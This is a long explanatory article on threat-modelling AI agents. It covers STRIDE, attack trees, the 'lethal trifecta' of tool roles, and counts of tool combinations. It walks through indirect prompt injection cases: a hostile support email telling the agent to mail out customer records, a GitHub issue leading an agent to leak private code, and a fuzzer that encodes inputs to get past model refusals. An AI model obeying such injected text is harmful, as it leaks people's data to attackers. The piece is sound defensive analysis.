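# Threat modelling for agentic AI systems: why threats and mitigations multiply with each tool and data flow

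## What a threat model is and what an AI agent adds to it

Threat modelling means studying a system's design to find out what could go wrong, and deciding what to do about each problem before an attacker or an accident causes it. A threat is a specific way someone could make a part of the system, or a path through it, cause harm. A mitigation is a control that prevents, detects or limits a threat, such as a password check, an audit log, or a rule that a person must approve large payments. Threat modelling is older than today's AI. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that Microsoft has had documented methods for it since 1999.

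An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading mail, querying a database or running code. Threat modelling developed around programs whose designers could say in advance which parts would pass data to which others. An agent decides this as it runs, and each new tool can be combined with the ones it already has, so the number of possible attacks grows faster than the number of tools.

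A company might put an agent in charge of its support mail and give it three tools. A mail reader fetches messages sent to the support address, a database tool looks up customers' names, addresses and past orders, and a mail sender sends messages to any address. This is an ordinary use of an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) names customer support as one of two especially promising uses of agents, and describes tools that pull up customer data and order histories.

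### Four questions

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises threat modelling around four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a picture. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and lists threats. For each threat, it answers "What are we going to do about it?", and at the end it asks "Did we do a good job?"

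The first question used to read "What are you building?", as in *How To Use This Book*, the introduction to Shostack's earlier book. He dropped "building" because it suggests that a team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts, when the part it is working on is the one it can still change easily. Focusing on the current work is sensible for most software but awkward for agents, because adding a tool, though a small part of the product, changes what an attacker can do with the finished parts.

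Besides adding a control to mitigate a risk, a team can answer the third question by eliminating the risk, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. The support company could have a clerk approve each outgoing message, remove the mail sender so that the agent only writes drafts, or accept an occasional wrong reply if it decides that this costs less than either change.

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, softens the last question to whether the job was good enough. But Shostack is wary of that wording, since nobody can easily say what would be enough. He has a point. In *Threat Modeling*, an article he co-wrote at Microsoft, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) conceded that the field had no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

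### Drawing the system and listing the threats

Hernan and colleagues answer the first question with a data flow diagram. A circle stands for a process, or running program. Two parallel lines stand for a data store, such as a file or a database, and a rectangle stands for an "interactor", a person or outside system that supplies or receives data. Arrows stand for data flows, the routes by which information passes between parts of the system. In a diagram of the support desk, the customers are a rectangle at the edge, the mailbox and the customer records are stores, and the agent is a circle in the middle with arrows to and from each of its tools.

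The analyst draws trust boundaries over this diagram as dotted lines. Nobody should trust data or requests that cross one without checking them. One boundary runs between the public and the mailbox, because anybody can write to a support address. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, place a less obvious one between the company's own model and its tools. They treat the model as an untrusted code generator, whose output the surrounding program must validate before it executes anything.

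After drawing the diagram, Hernan and colleagues check each part of it against six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Each category is the failure of one property that a secure system should have, and applies only to certain kinds of part.

| Category | Property that fails | Parts it applies to | A case at the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Processes, interactors | A stranger writes in a customer's name |
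| Tampering | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows | Someone alters an order record |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Processes, interactors | A customer denies having asked for the records the agent sent |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows | One customer's address reaches another customer |
| Denial of service | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows | A flood of junk mail keeps the agent from real customers |
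| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Processes | A stranger gets the agent to run a lookup that the stranger has no right to run |

The drill is tedious, and that is part of its value. The article's worked example is a system that collects sales files from laptops. A checklist question about tampering with one arrow revealed an attack that the whole discussion had overlooked, in which a salesperson could send the same genuine file twice and win a holiday on the doubled sales figures. But a checklist can miss threats, and *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) cites a study that found STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to missing them.

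An attack tree starts with a harmful outcome, which the analyst breaks into the steps and alternative methods that would produce it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut through the metal, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. Opening the safe is an OR node because any one of these methods is enough. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because the thief must listen in and the owner must say the combination aloud. If the analyst assigns a cost to each method, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

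The analyst can then test a defence on paper. In Schneier's figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment was to bribe the person who knew the combination, for $20,000. He supposed that paying that person better would raise the bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rose only to $60,000, because the thief could hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

### One turn of the agent's loop

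Both methods need a description of how the system behaves. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, works, and the support agent would work in much the same way.

Suppose a clerk types "answer the new mail". The program around the model builds a prompt, the text that the model will read, from the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the clerk's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which outputs either a final message to the clerk or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the mail reader. The program makes the call and appends whatever the tool returns to the prompt, in this case a customer's email asking where her order is. Then it queries the model again with the longer prompt. This time the model requests a database lookup, and the program runs it and appends the order record. On the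 next query, the model requests the mail sender and supplies a drafted reply. When the model stops requesting tools and writes "one message answered", the turn is over.

Real turns can be far longer. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. The next turn's prompt still includes the earlier conversation, so a message the agent read an hour ago can keep influencing it, unless the program has since replaced the history with a summary.

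Ordinary code sits between the model's request and the action, which matters for security because that code can block the request. How much it blocks varies by tool. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. Many other tools come from servers that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Codex's sandbox does not cover these tools, so the MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

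### Instructions and data share one channel

The customer's message could also be hostile. Below the question about the order, the sender might add a line telling the support assistant to look up the company's largest customers and mail their details to an outside address. The program appends that line to the prompt with the rest of the message, so the model reads the company's instructions, the clerk's request and the sender's added line as one sequence of text.

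This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when, as here, the text arrives in content the agent reads. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) he recalls naming it after SQL injection. He regrets that people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something embarrassing. Developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that prompt injection is not their problem.

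The comparison with SQL injection has also caused trouble. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, a web form, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers prevent this by keeping commands and values apart, so that the database cannot read a value as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may have no such fix. A model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from the tokens before it, and nothing inside it separates commands from values.

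Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. Bolin describes labels that rank the vendor's and the developer's text in a prompt above the user's. Other developers train models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, or use tags to separate outside content. David C accepts that such measures make a successful attack less likely, but he argues that they impose a distinction the underlying technology lacks, and he doubts that the risk will reach zero. His argument rests on how models work rather than on measurements, and newer models may well obey fewer hostile instructions than the ones he considered. A threat model needs only the weaker claim that the designer cannot rule the attack out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun start from that position and tell operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

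David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The stranger who wrote to the support desk cannot open the customer database, but could trick the agent, which has access, into opening it for them.

### A route that nobody can draw in advance

A model that hostile text can fool would be easier to contain if it always did the same things in the same order. Anthropic uses the term "workflows" for systems that work this way, with the sequence of model calls and tools fixed in code by developers. A workflow for the support desk might always read a message, look up the record that matches the sender's address and reply to that address. A hostile line in the message could spoil the wording of the reply, but it could not change which record is looked up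 or who receives the reply. An analyst could also map and inspect every step.

In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix the path beforehand, so an agent's documentation can't give its full route in advance. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software security foundation, describes a range of autonomy, from hard-coded steps to agents whose every decision depends on the conversation and the model's reasoning.

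The data flow diagram is still worth drawing, since it can show every tool and data flow. But all the flows meet at the model, so the diagram allows tool calls in any order, and the analyst cannot tell from it which order a given message will trigger. A test run does not settle this either, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, as Microsoft points out in its guidance on threat modelling for AI systems. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can even change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

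The part-by-part method suffers most from this. In the attack on the support desk, the mail reader reads mail, the database answers a query that the agent is entitled to make, and the mail sender sends a message. Each tool works as its designer intended, and the harm comes from the sequence. Twenty years ago, Hernan and colleagues admitted that they could not show that parts which are safe on their own stay safe together, and wrote that threats frequently appear only when people join systems into larger ones. OWASP makes the same point about agents, which can chain tools in unexpected ways and so get round security controls even where every tool enforces its own restrictions.

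Sources differ on how to adapt STRIDE for AI. OWASP holds that it needs extending because it is rooted in traditional software flaws, and *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of the agent software OpenClaw, used four of the original six categories and added none. It left out denial of service, which reading source code cannot reveal, and repudiation, which was outside its purpose. It split tampering into hostile text that enters the prompt and hostile data that steers a tool. At each trust boundary, the auditors asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits in between. These questions seem a bigger improvement than a seventh category, because they make the analyst trace a short path from entry point to consequence instead of examining a single component.

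Shostack would urge some restraint here. He writes that analysts preoccupied with "compositional threats" look at larger and larger parts of a system, and that the team can act on a shrinking share of what they find.

### Three roles and the lethal trifecta

One family of dangerous paths can be described without knowing the order of calls. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a way to get text in front of the model, private data for the model to read, and a way to send that data out. Tools supply all three. At the support desk, the mail reader is the untrusted source, the customer database is the sensitive reader, and the mail sender is the outbound tool. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

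In Schneier's terms, the theft is an AND node, so it fails if any one role is missing. Under each role is an OR node, because any tool that can fill the role is enough. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of vulnerability. He reports that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, which removes one of the roles. People who choose and connect tools themselves have no vendor to do this for them.

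A tool's name does not reliably indicate its role. Willison warns that anything that can make a web request can send data out, even by loading an image or offering the user a link to click. One tool may also play several roles. GitHub's MCP server provided the whole trifecta by itself because it could read public issues, which any outsider can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that made the private material visible.

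The trifecta covers only data theft. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a coding assistant that fetches a popular software project, finds an instruction in its README file to download and run a program, and follows it. The attacker's code then runs on the user's machine, and the attack doesn't require any private data to leave it.

The support agent will not stay at three tools. The company later gives it a web browser for checking couriers' tracking pages, a shared drive where staff keep contracts and suppliers drop off files, and a team chat that includes guests from partner firms. The browser takes in pages that strangers wrote, and every request it makes can carry data out in the web address. On the drive, the suppliers' files sit next to the contracts. The chat brings in the guests' words and delivers the agent's words to them. Assuming that the support mailbox holds nothing worth stealing,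 the roles fall out like this:

| Tool | Untrusted source | Sensitive reader | Outbound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | yes | | |
| Customer database | | yes | |
| Mail sender | | | yes |
| Web browser (added later) | yes | | yes |
| Shared drive (added later) | yes | yes | |
| Team chat (added later) | yes | | yes |

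## Counting threats: parts, pairs and chains

Adding the browser, the shared drive and the team chat doubles the support desk's number of tools. How much the number of threats grows depends on what the analyst counts. A list of threats to each tool doubles in length, while a list of ways to steal data through the agent grows from 1 entry to 24.

### Parts and pairs

In the part-by-part method a tool is a process, so all six STRIDE categories apply to it. Two arrows connect it to the agent, one in each direction, and three categories apply to each arrow. Each tool therefore gives the analyst 12 possible threats to consider. The total grows in proportion to the number of tools, from 36 for three tools to 72 for six.

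The number of pairs grows faster, because the result of one tool call can influence another call. At the original support desk, a message from the mail reader can determine which record the agent looks up in the database and what the mail sender writes. The agent may copy an address from a database record into an outgoing reply, or search the mailbox for the customer's older messages because of what the record contains. The mail sender can in principle also influence the other two tools, which makes six ordered pairs. Order matters because a message that steers a database lookup is a different problem from a record that steers a mail search.

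Each of n tools can influence the n-1 others, so there are n(n-1) ordered pairs. A new tool adds 2n pairs, because it can influence each of the n existing tools and each of them can influence it. The browser joins three tools and adds 6 pairs, the drive then adds 8, and the chat adds 10, so the total goes from 6 to 12, 20 and 30. These counts leave out a tool's influence on its own next call, as when the browser follows a link from one page to another. Including those gives n² pairs.

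The data flow diagram doesn't show these pairs as arrows, because all the flows meet at the model. Each new tool adds only two arrows, so the diagram stays simple while the number of possible influences grows.

### Chains and subsets

An attack can need more than two calls. If an agent with n tools makes exactly k calls and may use any tool at each step, there are n^k possible chains. Six tools and three calls give 216 chains. If no tool may be repeated, there are n(n-1)(n-2) chains of three calls, or 120 for six tools.

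Subsets of tools matter when people can switch tools on and off. Suppose the company lets each clerk choose which tools the agent may use. Each added tool can be on or off, so it doubles the number of possible configurations, and n tools give 2^n configurations, including the one with no tools.

| What the analyst counts | Formula | 3 tools | 4 tools | 5 tools | 6 tools | 20 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
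| Threats per part | 12n | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 240 |
| Ordered pairs | n(n-1) | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 380 |
| Chains of three calls | n^3 | 27 | 64 | 125 | 216 | 8,000 |
| Subsets of tools | 2^n | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,048,576 |

All but the last of these formulas are polynomial, meaning that n has only fixed exponents. The last, the number of subsets, is exponential because n is itself the exponent. Doubling the number of tools doubles the number of threats to individual parts, roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the three-call chains by eight, but it squares the number of subsets. This difference can be hard to see in small systems, because with two to nine tools there are fewer subsets than three-call chains.

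People use "combinatorial" loosely for every row of the table below the first. Readers warned that threats grow combinatorially can't tell whether a seventh tool adds 12 pairs or doubles the total. It may also be unclear whether the growth is in tools or in steps, and the difference matters because n^k is polynomial in the number of tools, n, but exponential in the number of steps, k.

The faster-growing formulas can also make a small system look worse than it is. If each ordered pair held exactly one threat, pair threats would outnumber per-part threats only in systems with fourteen or more tools. For a team with three or four tools, most of the work is still in the per-part threats.

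### Counting data thefts

Counting pairs and chains treats a calculator and a customer database alike. It is more informative to count tools by the three roles in a data theft: bringing in untrusted content, reading sensitive data, and sending data out. Any tool that can fill a role will do, so the number of combinations is the product of the number of tools in each role.

| Tools at the support desk | Untrusted sources | Sensitive readers | Outbound tools | Combinations |
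|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader, database, mail sender | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the web browser | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| With the shared drive | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| With the team chat | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

These figures allow one tool to fill two roles in the same theft, as when the browser both brings in a hostile page's instruction and sends the data out. If each theft must use three different tools, the counts are 1, 3, 8 and 17.

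The number of combinations a seventh tool adds depends on its roles. A calculator adds none. A public feedback form that the agent reads is one more untrusted source. An attacker can combine it with two tools that read sensitive data and three outbound tools, so it adds 6 combinations. A second customer database adds 12. A tool that plays all three roles, as GitHub's MCP server did, adds 36, more than the six existing tools produce together.

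This count is polynomial too. Even if every tool played every role, n tools would give n^3 combinations. If every tool played only one role, the maximum would be (n/3)^3, reached when the roles are evenly split. For large n, both totals are far smaller than 2^n.

### Who claims that threats multiply

Most published versions of the growth claim are vaguer than this. In joint guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warn that every individual component "widens the attack surface", meaning the set of places where an attacker can try to get in or interfere. They don't specify how fast it grows, so the claim would hold whether each tool added the same amount to the surface or doubled it.

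The agencies support the claim with reasoning and invented scenarios, but give no counts. In one scenario, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to an agent that handles customer support tickets, and gives the component broad access without a proper review. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's account-management functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario makes a stronger point than the sentence about individual components, because the damage depends on what else the agent can reach, but a single scenario can't show how fast threats grow.

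*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) similarly argues that expanding an agent's capabilities directly increases its attack surface, and it too does not say at what rate. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting paths in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. They note that a simple chatbot has only one attack vector, from the user's input to the model's output, whereas a multi-agent system has vectors between components, such as from memory to model or from model to tools. This is an argument about pairs, though they give no formula. The 128 papers they draw on are good evidence that many kinds of attack exist, but weak evidence of how the number changes with each tool.

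Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) make the boldest version of this claim in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They list what an agent adds to a language model, including tools, a memory store, credentials, a file system and channels to other agents, and write that the attack surface grows "with the product of the additions rather than their sum". They do not derive this. Their best support is an example in which a file reader and an email sender, each harmless alone, can leak data when combined. The same chapter includes a calculation, but it is about authority passing along a chain of agents and uses parameters that they call illustrative.

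The product claim cannot be right if taken literally, because an agent with five tools and no memory store would have an attack surface of zero. It is reasonable for attacks that need one part of each kind, such as data theft. Even then, the product starts out smaller than the sum. The original support desk had three filled roles and one combination, and adding the browser raised these to five and four. The product exceeded the sum only when the shared drive was added, which made seven filled roles and 12 combinations.

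The agencies and Darapaneni and colleagues may be counting different things. If an attack surface is a set of entry points, each new tool adds a few. The product is a count of the routes that start at those points.

### Most sequences lead nowhere

These formulas all give upper bounds, and most of what they count is arguably impossible or harmless. The mail sender returns little more than a confirmation, so the five pairs in which it influences another tool pose almost no threat. A chain that checks a parcel, reads a contract and checks the parcel again may waste time, but it causes no data loss.

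The support desk is small enough that we can test this objection by counting every sequence of three calls to three different tools. A sequence is dangerous if it includes an outbound call after the agent has read both outside text and private data. We assume that one search of the shared drive can return a supplier's file and a contract together. With three tools, 2 of the 6 possible sequences are dangerous. With four tools, 6 of 24 are dangerous, with five, 22 of 60, and with six, 44 of 120.

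Most sequences are harmless, as the sceptic says, but the harmless share doesn't grow. The total number of sequences was multiplied by 20 and the number of dangerous ones by 22, because each added tool plays two dangerous roles. Had the company added a calculator, a spell checker and a unit converter instead, there would still be 120 sequences, but only 2 would be dangerous. Growth claims based only on the number of tools therefore have a serious weakness, since that number would be the same for both support desks.

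Another limitation is that the test counts the attacks that the connections permit, not how often they would succeed. Real agents may refuse many of the hostile instructions.

### What research on network attacks found

Security researchers faced the same problem two decades ago, with networked computers instead of tools. An attacker often breaks into one machine to reach another, and an attack graph maps the ways to chain such steps together.

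In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues built a tool that generates these graphs automatically. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints their work. Their example has two target machines behind a firewall and four types of attack step. One successful route has four steps. The intruder takes over the first machine through a flaw in its remote-access software, plants a file that makes the second machine trust the first, logs in to the second machine from the first, and exploits a flaw there to gain full control.

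The tool describes the whole network at each moment as a state. This small network needed 91 yes-or-no facts, which allow 2^91 states, or about 2.5 × 10^27, but only 101 of them were reachable. That supports the sceptic, since the theoretical maximum exceeded the reachable number by 25 orders of magnitude. But when the researchers added two machines, four types of attack step and several new vulnerabilities, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190, about 61 times as many. The tool took 2 hours instead of about 5 seconds, mostly to build the graph, a step the researchers expected to speed up.

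In 2002 Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik proposed a way to avoid the explosion in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*. They assumed monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a capability once gained and that no attack step makes another impossible. Under this assumption, the analyst can record, for each fact, only whether the attacker can ever make it true, instead of tracking the state of the whole network.

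Their procedure starts with a list of facts that already hold, such as which machines can connect to which. In each round, it applies every attack step whose conditions are met and adds the resulting facts to the list. It stops when a round adds nothing. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so with A possible facts there can be at most A rounds. Each round compares at most A facts with E attack steps, so the whole analysis takes time at most proportional to A² × E. The number of attack steps is polynomial in the number of machines, because an attack type that involves two machines has one step for each pair, and the rarer type that involves three has one for each triple.

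*FASHION* (2019) shows how much smaller an attack graph can be when it records dependencies instead of states. With k capabilities, a state graph has 2^k nodes, one for every set of capabilities the attacker might hold. A dependency graph has k nodes for the capabilities, plus nodes for the attack steps. For 20 capabilities, the state graph has about a million nodes, while the dependency graph has 20 plus those for the attack steps. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (2006), Ou, Boyer and McQueen reached a similar result with a graph of logical dependencies whose size is always polynomial in the size of the network.

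Part of the saving comes from ignoring order. At the support desk, the agent might read the hostile message before or after the customer record. A graph of states contains both sequences, while a monotone analysis records only that the agent has read both. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) says monotonicity removes this kind of needless permutation.

Ammann and colleagues also worked through an example similar to Sheyner's, with the attacker's machine and two targets. Their four attack types produced 30 concrete steps, which in principle allow 657,720 sequences of four different steps. Only 8 of the steps contributed to any attack that reached the goal with no unnecessary steps, and those 8 formed three chains.

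Specific requirements may rule out a much smaller share of the possible chains in an agent system than in a network. A network attack step may need a certain program running on a certain machine. At the support desk, every tool result goes into the same prompt, and the model can turn text from almost any tool into a request to any other.

### The support desk as a short list of facts

If monotonicity holds, though, that shared prompt makes agents easier to analyse. For data theft, the analyst can track three facts: outside text has entered the prompt, private data has entered the prompt, and private data has left the company. Four tools can make the first fact true, two can make the second true, and three can make the third true once the first two hold. That makes 9 rules (4 + 2 + 3), which cover all 24 combinations of tools (4 × 2 × 3).

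A desk with ten times as many tools in the same proportions would have 90 rules and 24,000 combinations. By Ammann and colleagues' formula, the analysis would need at most 810 comparisons, up from at most 81, to show whether a theft is possible without listing the routes.

This weakens the claim that threat modelling becomes unmanageable because the routes multiply. The analyst's work on this question can grow in proportion to the number of tools, even though the attacker's choices grow much faster. But a compact map doesn't remove any routes, and a team that wants to write each one out, test it or assign it an owner still has 24,000 to cover.

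Three facts are also too coarse to distinguish a customer's address from a supplier contract, or a guest in the team chat from a stranger with a web server. An analyst who cares about these differences needs more facts and rules. The count should stay polynomial as long as each rule involves only a few parts.

### Whether an agent's attacker keeps what they gain

Monotonicity fits agents well within a single conversation, because whatever the agent has read normally stays in the prompt. For example, if the prompt already contains a hostile line or a customer record, opening a web page doesn't remove it.

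Some attacks on an agent have effects that outlast the conversation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list where each kind of attack persists. An injected prompt lasts for the session, but planted documents stay in a search index, corrupted memories stay in the memory store, and a compromised component stays in the channel that delivers its updates. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an agent that reads a poisoned attachment and remembers a "learned fact" about which refunds need no review, which then affects every later case of that type.

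Permissions can also persist by mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check an agent's permission only at startup. An attacker can keep using that permission after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

But an attacker can also lose progress against an agent. The session may end, the program may replace the history with a summary that happens to omit the hostile line, or an access token may expire. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which the token that one agent passes to another lasts 900 seconds and comes with a budget of five steps, and the attacker can't recover a step once it is used.

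Ammann and colleagues considered a similar case, in which one attack step occupies a network port (a numbered connection point on a machine) that a second attack also needs. They argued that a clever attacker could switch back and forth between the two attacks, so it was reasonable to treat the port as still available. An attacker can't recover a used step this way. Ammann and colleagues also chose not to model an attacker who gets caught, but a clerk who notices a strange reply can shut the support agent down.

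Defences can deliberately break the assumption. Suppose the program puts a taint label on a session once the agent has read untrusted text, and then blocks the mail sender. An attacker who gains influence over the prompt thereby loses the ability to send mail. Sending now requires that the session has *not* read outside text, and Ammann and colleagues' method does not allow conditions that contain "not".

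These failures mostly cause false alarms. An analysis that ignores expiry dates, budgets and taint labels overestimates the attacker's power, so it will report some attacks that cannot happen, but it will not miss any that a more detailed model of the same tools would have found. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) acknowledges that monotonicity does not always apply but considers it reasonable in most cases. That seems fair for agents too, provided that the team treats the result as a warning and not as a count of real attacks.

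Attack steps that only sometimes work are harder to analyse. In Ammann and colleagues' model, a step works whenever its conditions hold, but a hostile email may fool a model on one run and fail on the next. An analyst can still find out whether a theft is possible by treating every step that might work as one that does. To estimate how likely the theft is, the analyst has to consider all the paths again, and *FASHION* points out that a graph with cycles can have infinitely many. The graph for an agent that keeps returning to its mailbox and browser has many cycles.

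The analysis also needs a complete list of what each tool can do. Ammann and colleagues could describe their attack steps in terms of known flaws in known programs, but an agent's tools are often general-purpose, and a team may discover a tool's role only after connecting it. If the shared drive turns out to let the agent send file links to outsiders, it becomes a fourth outbound tool, and the number of combinations rises from 24 to 32 even though no one added a tool.

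## Evidence that harm comes from combinations of tools

Pairs, chains and roles describe what an agent's connections permit, but experiments are needed to show whether attackers can use those connections. Since 2025, several research teams have run such experiments and found many ways to do harm by combining tools that each work as designed. They learned much less about how quickly the harmful combinations multiply as an agent gets more tools.

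### The GitHub exploit, call by call

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could get private code out through GitHub's official MCP server without breaking any of its tools. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Suppose a developer owns one of each and connects an agent that has access to both. The theft then takes four steps:

1. A stranger files an issue in the public repository and adds instructions for AI agents below the bug report.
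2. The developer asks the agent to look through the open issues. The agent calls the tool that reads issues, and the stranger's text enters the prompt.
3. The agent follows the instructions and calls the tool that reads files, this time on the private repository. GitHub allows the call because the developer gave the agent access.
4. The agent opens a pull request in the public repository and copies the private material into it, where the stranger can read it.

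A reviewer who examined these tools one at a time would find nothing to fix. To stop the theft, the developer has to remove one of the steps, for example by giving the agent access to only one repository at a time. A company that approves connections server by server would also have approved the whole chain at once, because one server provides all the tools used in it.

Some incidents don't involve a combination of tools. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of project-management software, that exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations. The server had failed to keep its customers' data separate. Checking each part of a system on its own is the right way to look for a flaw like that.

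### How many vulnerabilities need more than one tool

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools between them, to find out how many vulnerabilities need several tools. It used a fuzzer, a program that feeds a system many hostile inputs and checks for dangerous effects.

The fuzzer first searches the tools' source code for operations that an attacker would want to reach, such as running a shell command or querying a database. It keeps a tool only if its inputs can influence that operation, which left 199 risky tools. From each risky tool, it works backwards to other tools whose output could reach it, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would use, which left 2,388. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found 183 correct, with an average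 length of nearly five tools.

Next, the fuzzer tries to make the agent follow each chain. It writes a request that asks for the steps in order, then rewrites it based on what the agent does until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains. Finally, the fuzzer plants a hostile input, either in the user's request or in content that a tool fetches. If the model refuses, the fuzzer splits the input into pieces or encodes it and tries again. It reports a vulnerability only if the hostile input reaches the dangerous operation.

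The fuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. In the researchers' example of a risky chain, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug. The agent finds a patch with a web search, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's code run on the machine.

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, describe this result as an almost fivefold higher incidence of multi-tool vulnerabilities. That overstates the result, because incidence measures cases relative to opportunities, and the fuzzer had far more chains to try than risky tools. If it tested each risky tool once by itself, about 32% of those tests succeeded, compared with about 14% of the chains it could run. This rough comparison suggests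 that the incidence was higher for single tools.

The method favoured multi-tool findings in other ways too. Wu and colleagues included only applications that could use several tools for a task, and they built the fuzzer to look for chains. When they switched off the part that finds chains, the total fell from 365 vulnerabilities to 63, the same as the number of single-tool vulnerabilities. Some of the 365 must also share a risky tool, since they end in at most 199 such tools. If an attacker can reach the same code runner through a downloaded page, a saved file or a database record, an analyst could count that as three vulnerabilities or one.

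The study also does not show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. In 225 of the 365 cases, the hostile input came from the user. Only the other 140 resemble the stranger's email at the support desk, and even in those the fuzzer had tuned the user's request to produce the intended sequence of tool calls. In a sample of chains, agents given the first, untuned version of the request followed that sequence in only 27% of runs.

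Wu and colleagues provide a useful check on the formulas. Their applications had an average of 50 tools. Fifty tools give 2,450 ordered pairs and 125,000 chains of three calls, yet the fuzzer found an average of 119 plausible chains and 15 multi-tool vulnerabilities per application. The sceptic is right that most sequences don't lead to an attack. But the fuzzer looked for only five kinds of attack, all of which misuse an operation in a tool's code, such as a database query or a request to an internal web address. It would not have counted the theft at the support desk, where the agent simply mails customer records to a stranger.

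Despite these objections, the researchers would have missed most of the routes they found if they had tested one tool at a time.

### How common the three roles are

For data theft, it matters how many tools can play each of the three roles. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) classified publicly available tools by role. The sample was 1,360 MCP servers, offering 12,230 tools, collected from two public directories and a list on GitHub.

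A language model read each tool's description and assigned it any roles it seemed able to play. Three reviewers checked these assignments and settled disagreements by majority vote. At this stage, 5,666 tools looked capable of at least one role. The researchers then ran those tools in Cursor, a programming assistant, planting fake secrets and marking web content where they could. They examined the logs to see whether each tool fetched, read or sent what its description suggested, and confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all the tools studied.

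| What the tool can do | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Only bring in outside content | 472 |
| Only read private data | 391 |
| Only send data out | 180 |
| Exactly two of these | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

In this collection, 487 tools could serve as untrusted sources, 406 as sensitive readers and 190 as outbound tools, with tools that have several roles counted under each. Just two could carry out a whole theft alone. One of them runs any shell command it receives, so it can fetch a page, open a file and upload the contents. For almost every other theft, an attacker would have to combine tools. This is a firmer basis for multiplying the number of tools in each role than general statements about growing attack surfaces.

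These numbers are probably too low because some servers were hard to test. About 30% required access tokens that were hard to obtain, some needed elaborate supporting software, and several did not run reliably even when set up correctly. A tool may therefore have failed the test because it is harmless or because the researchers never got it to work. This could also explain why they found only two *servers* that covered all three roles, since mail and office services usually require an account and tend to offer both reading and sending.

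### The same chain against different models

Even with the right tools in place, a theft succeeds only if the model follows the hostile text. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, each with one tool that reads untrusted content, one that reads sensitive data and one that sends data out. Nine were random combinations of popular tools from different servers, and the tenth took all three tools from a Microsoft 365 server. The researchers planted instructions in content the first tool would retrieve, gave Cursor a routine request to read that content, and let it act without asking for approval.

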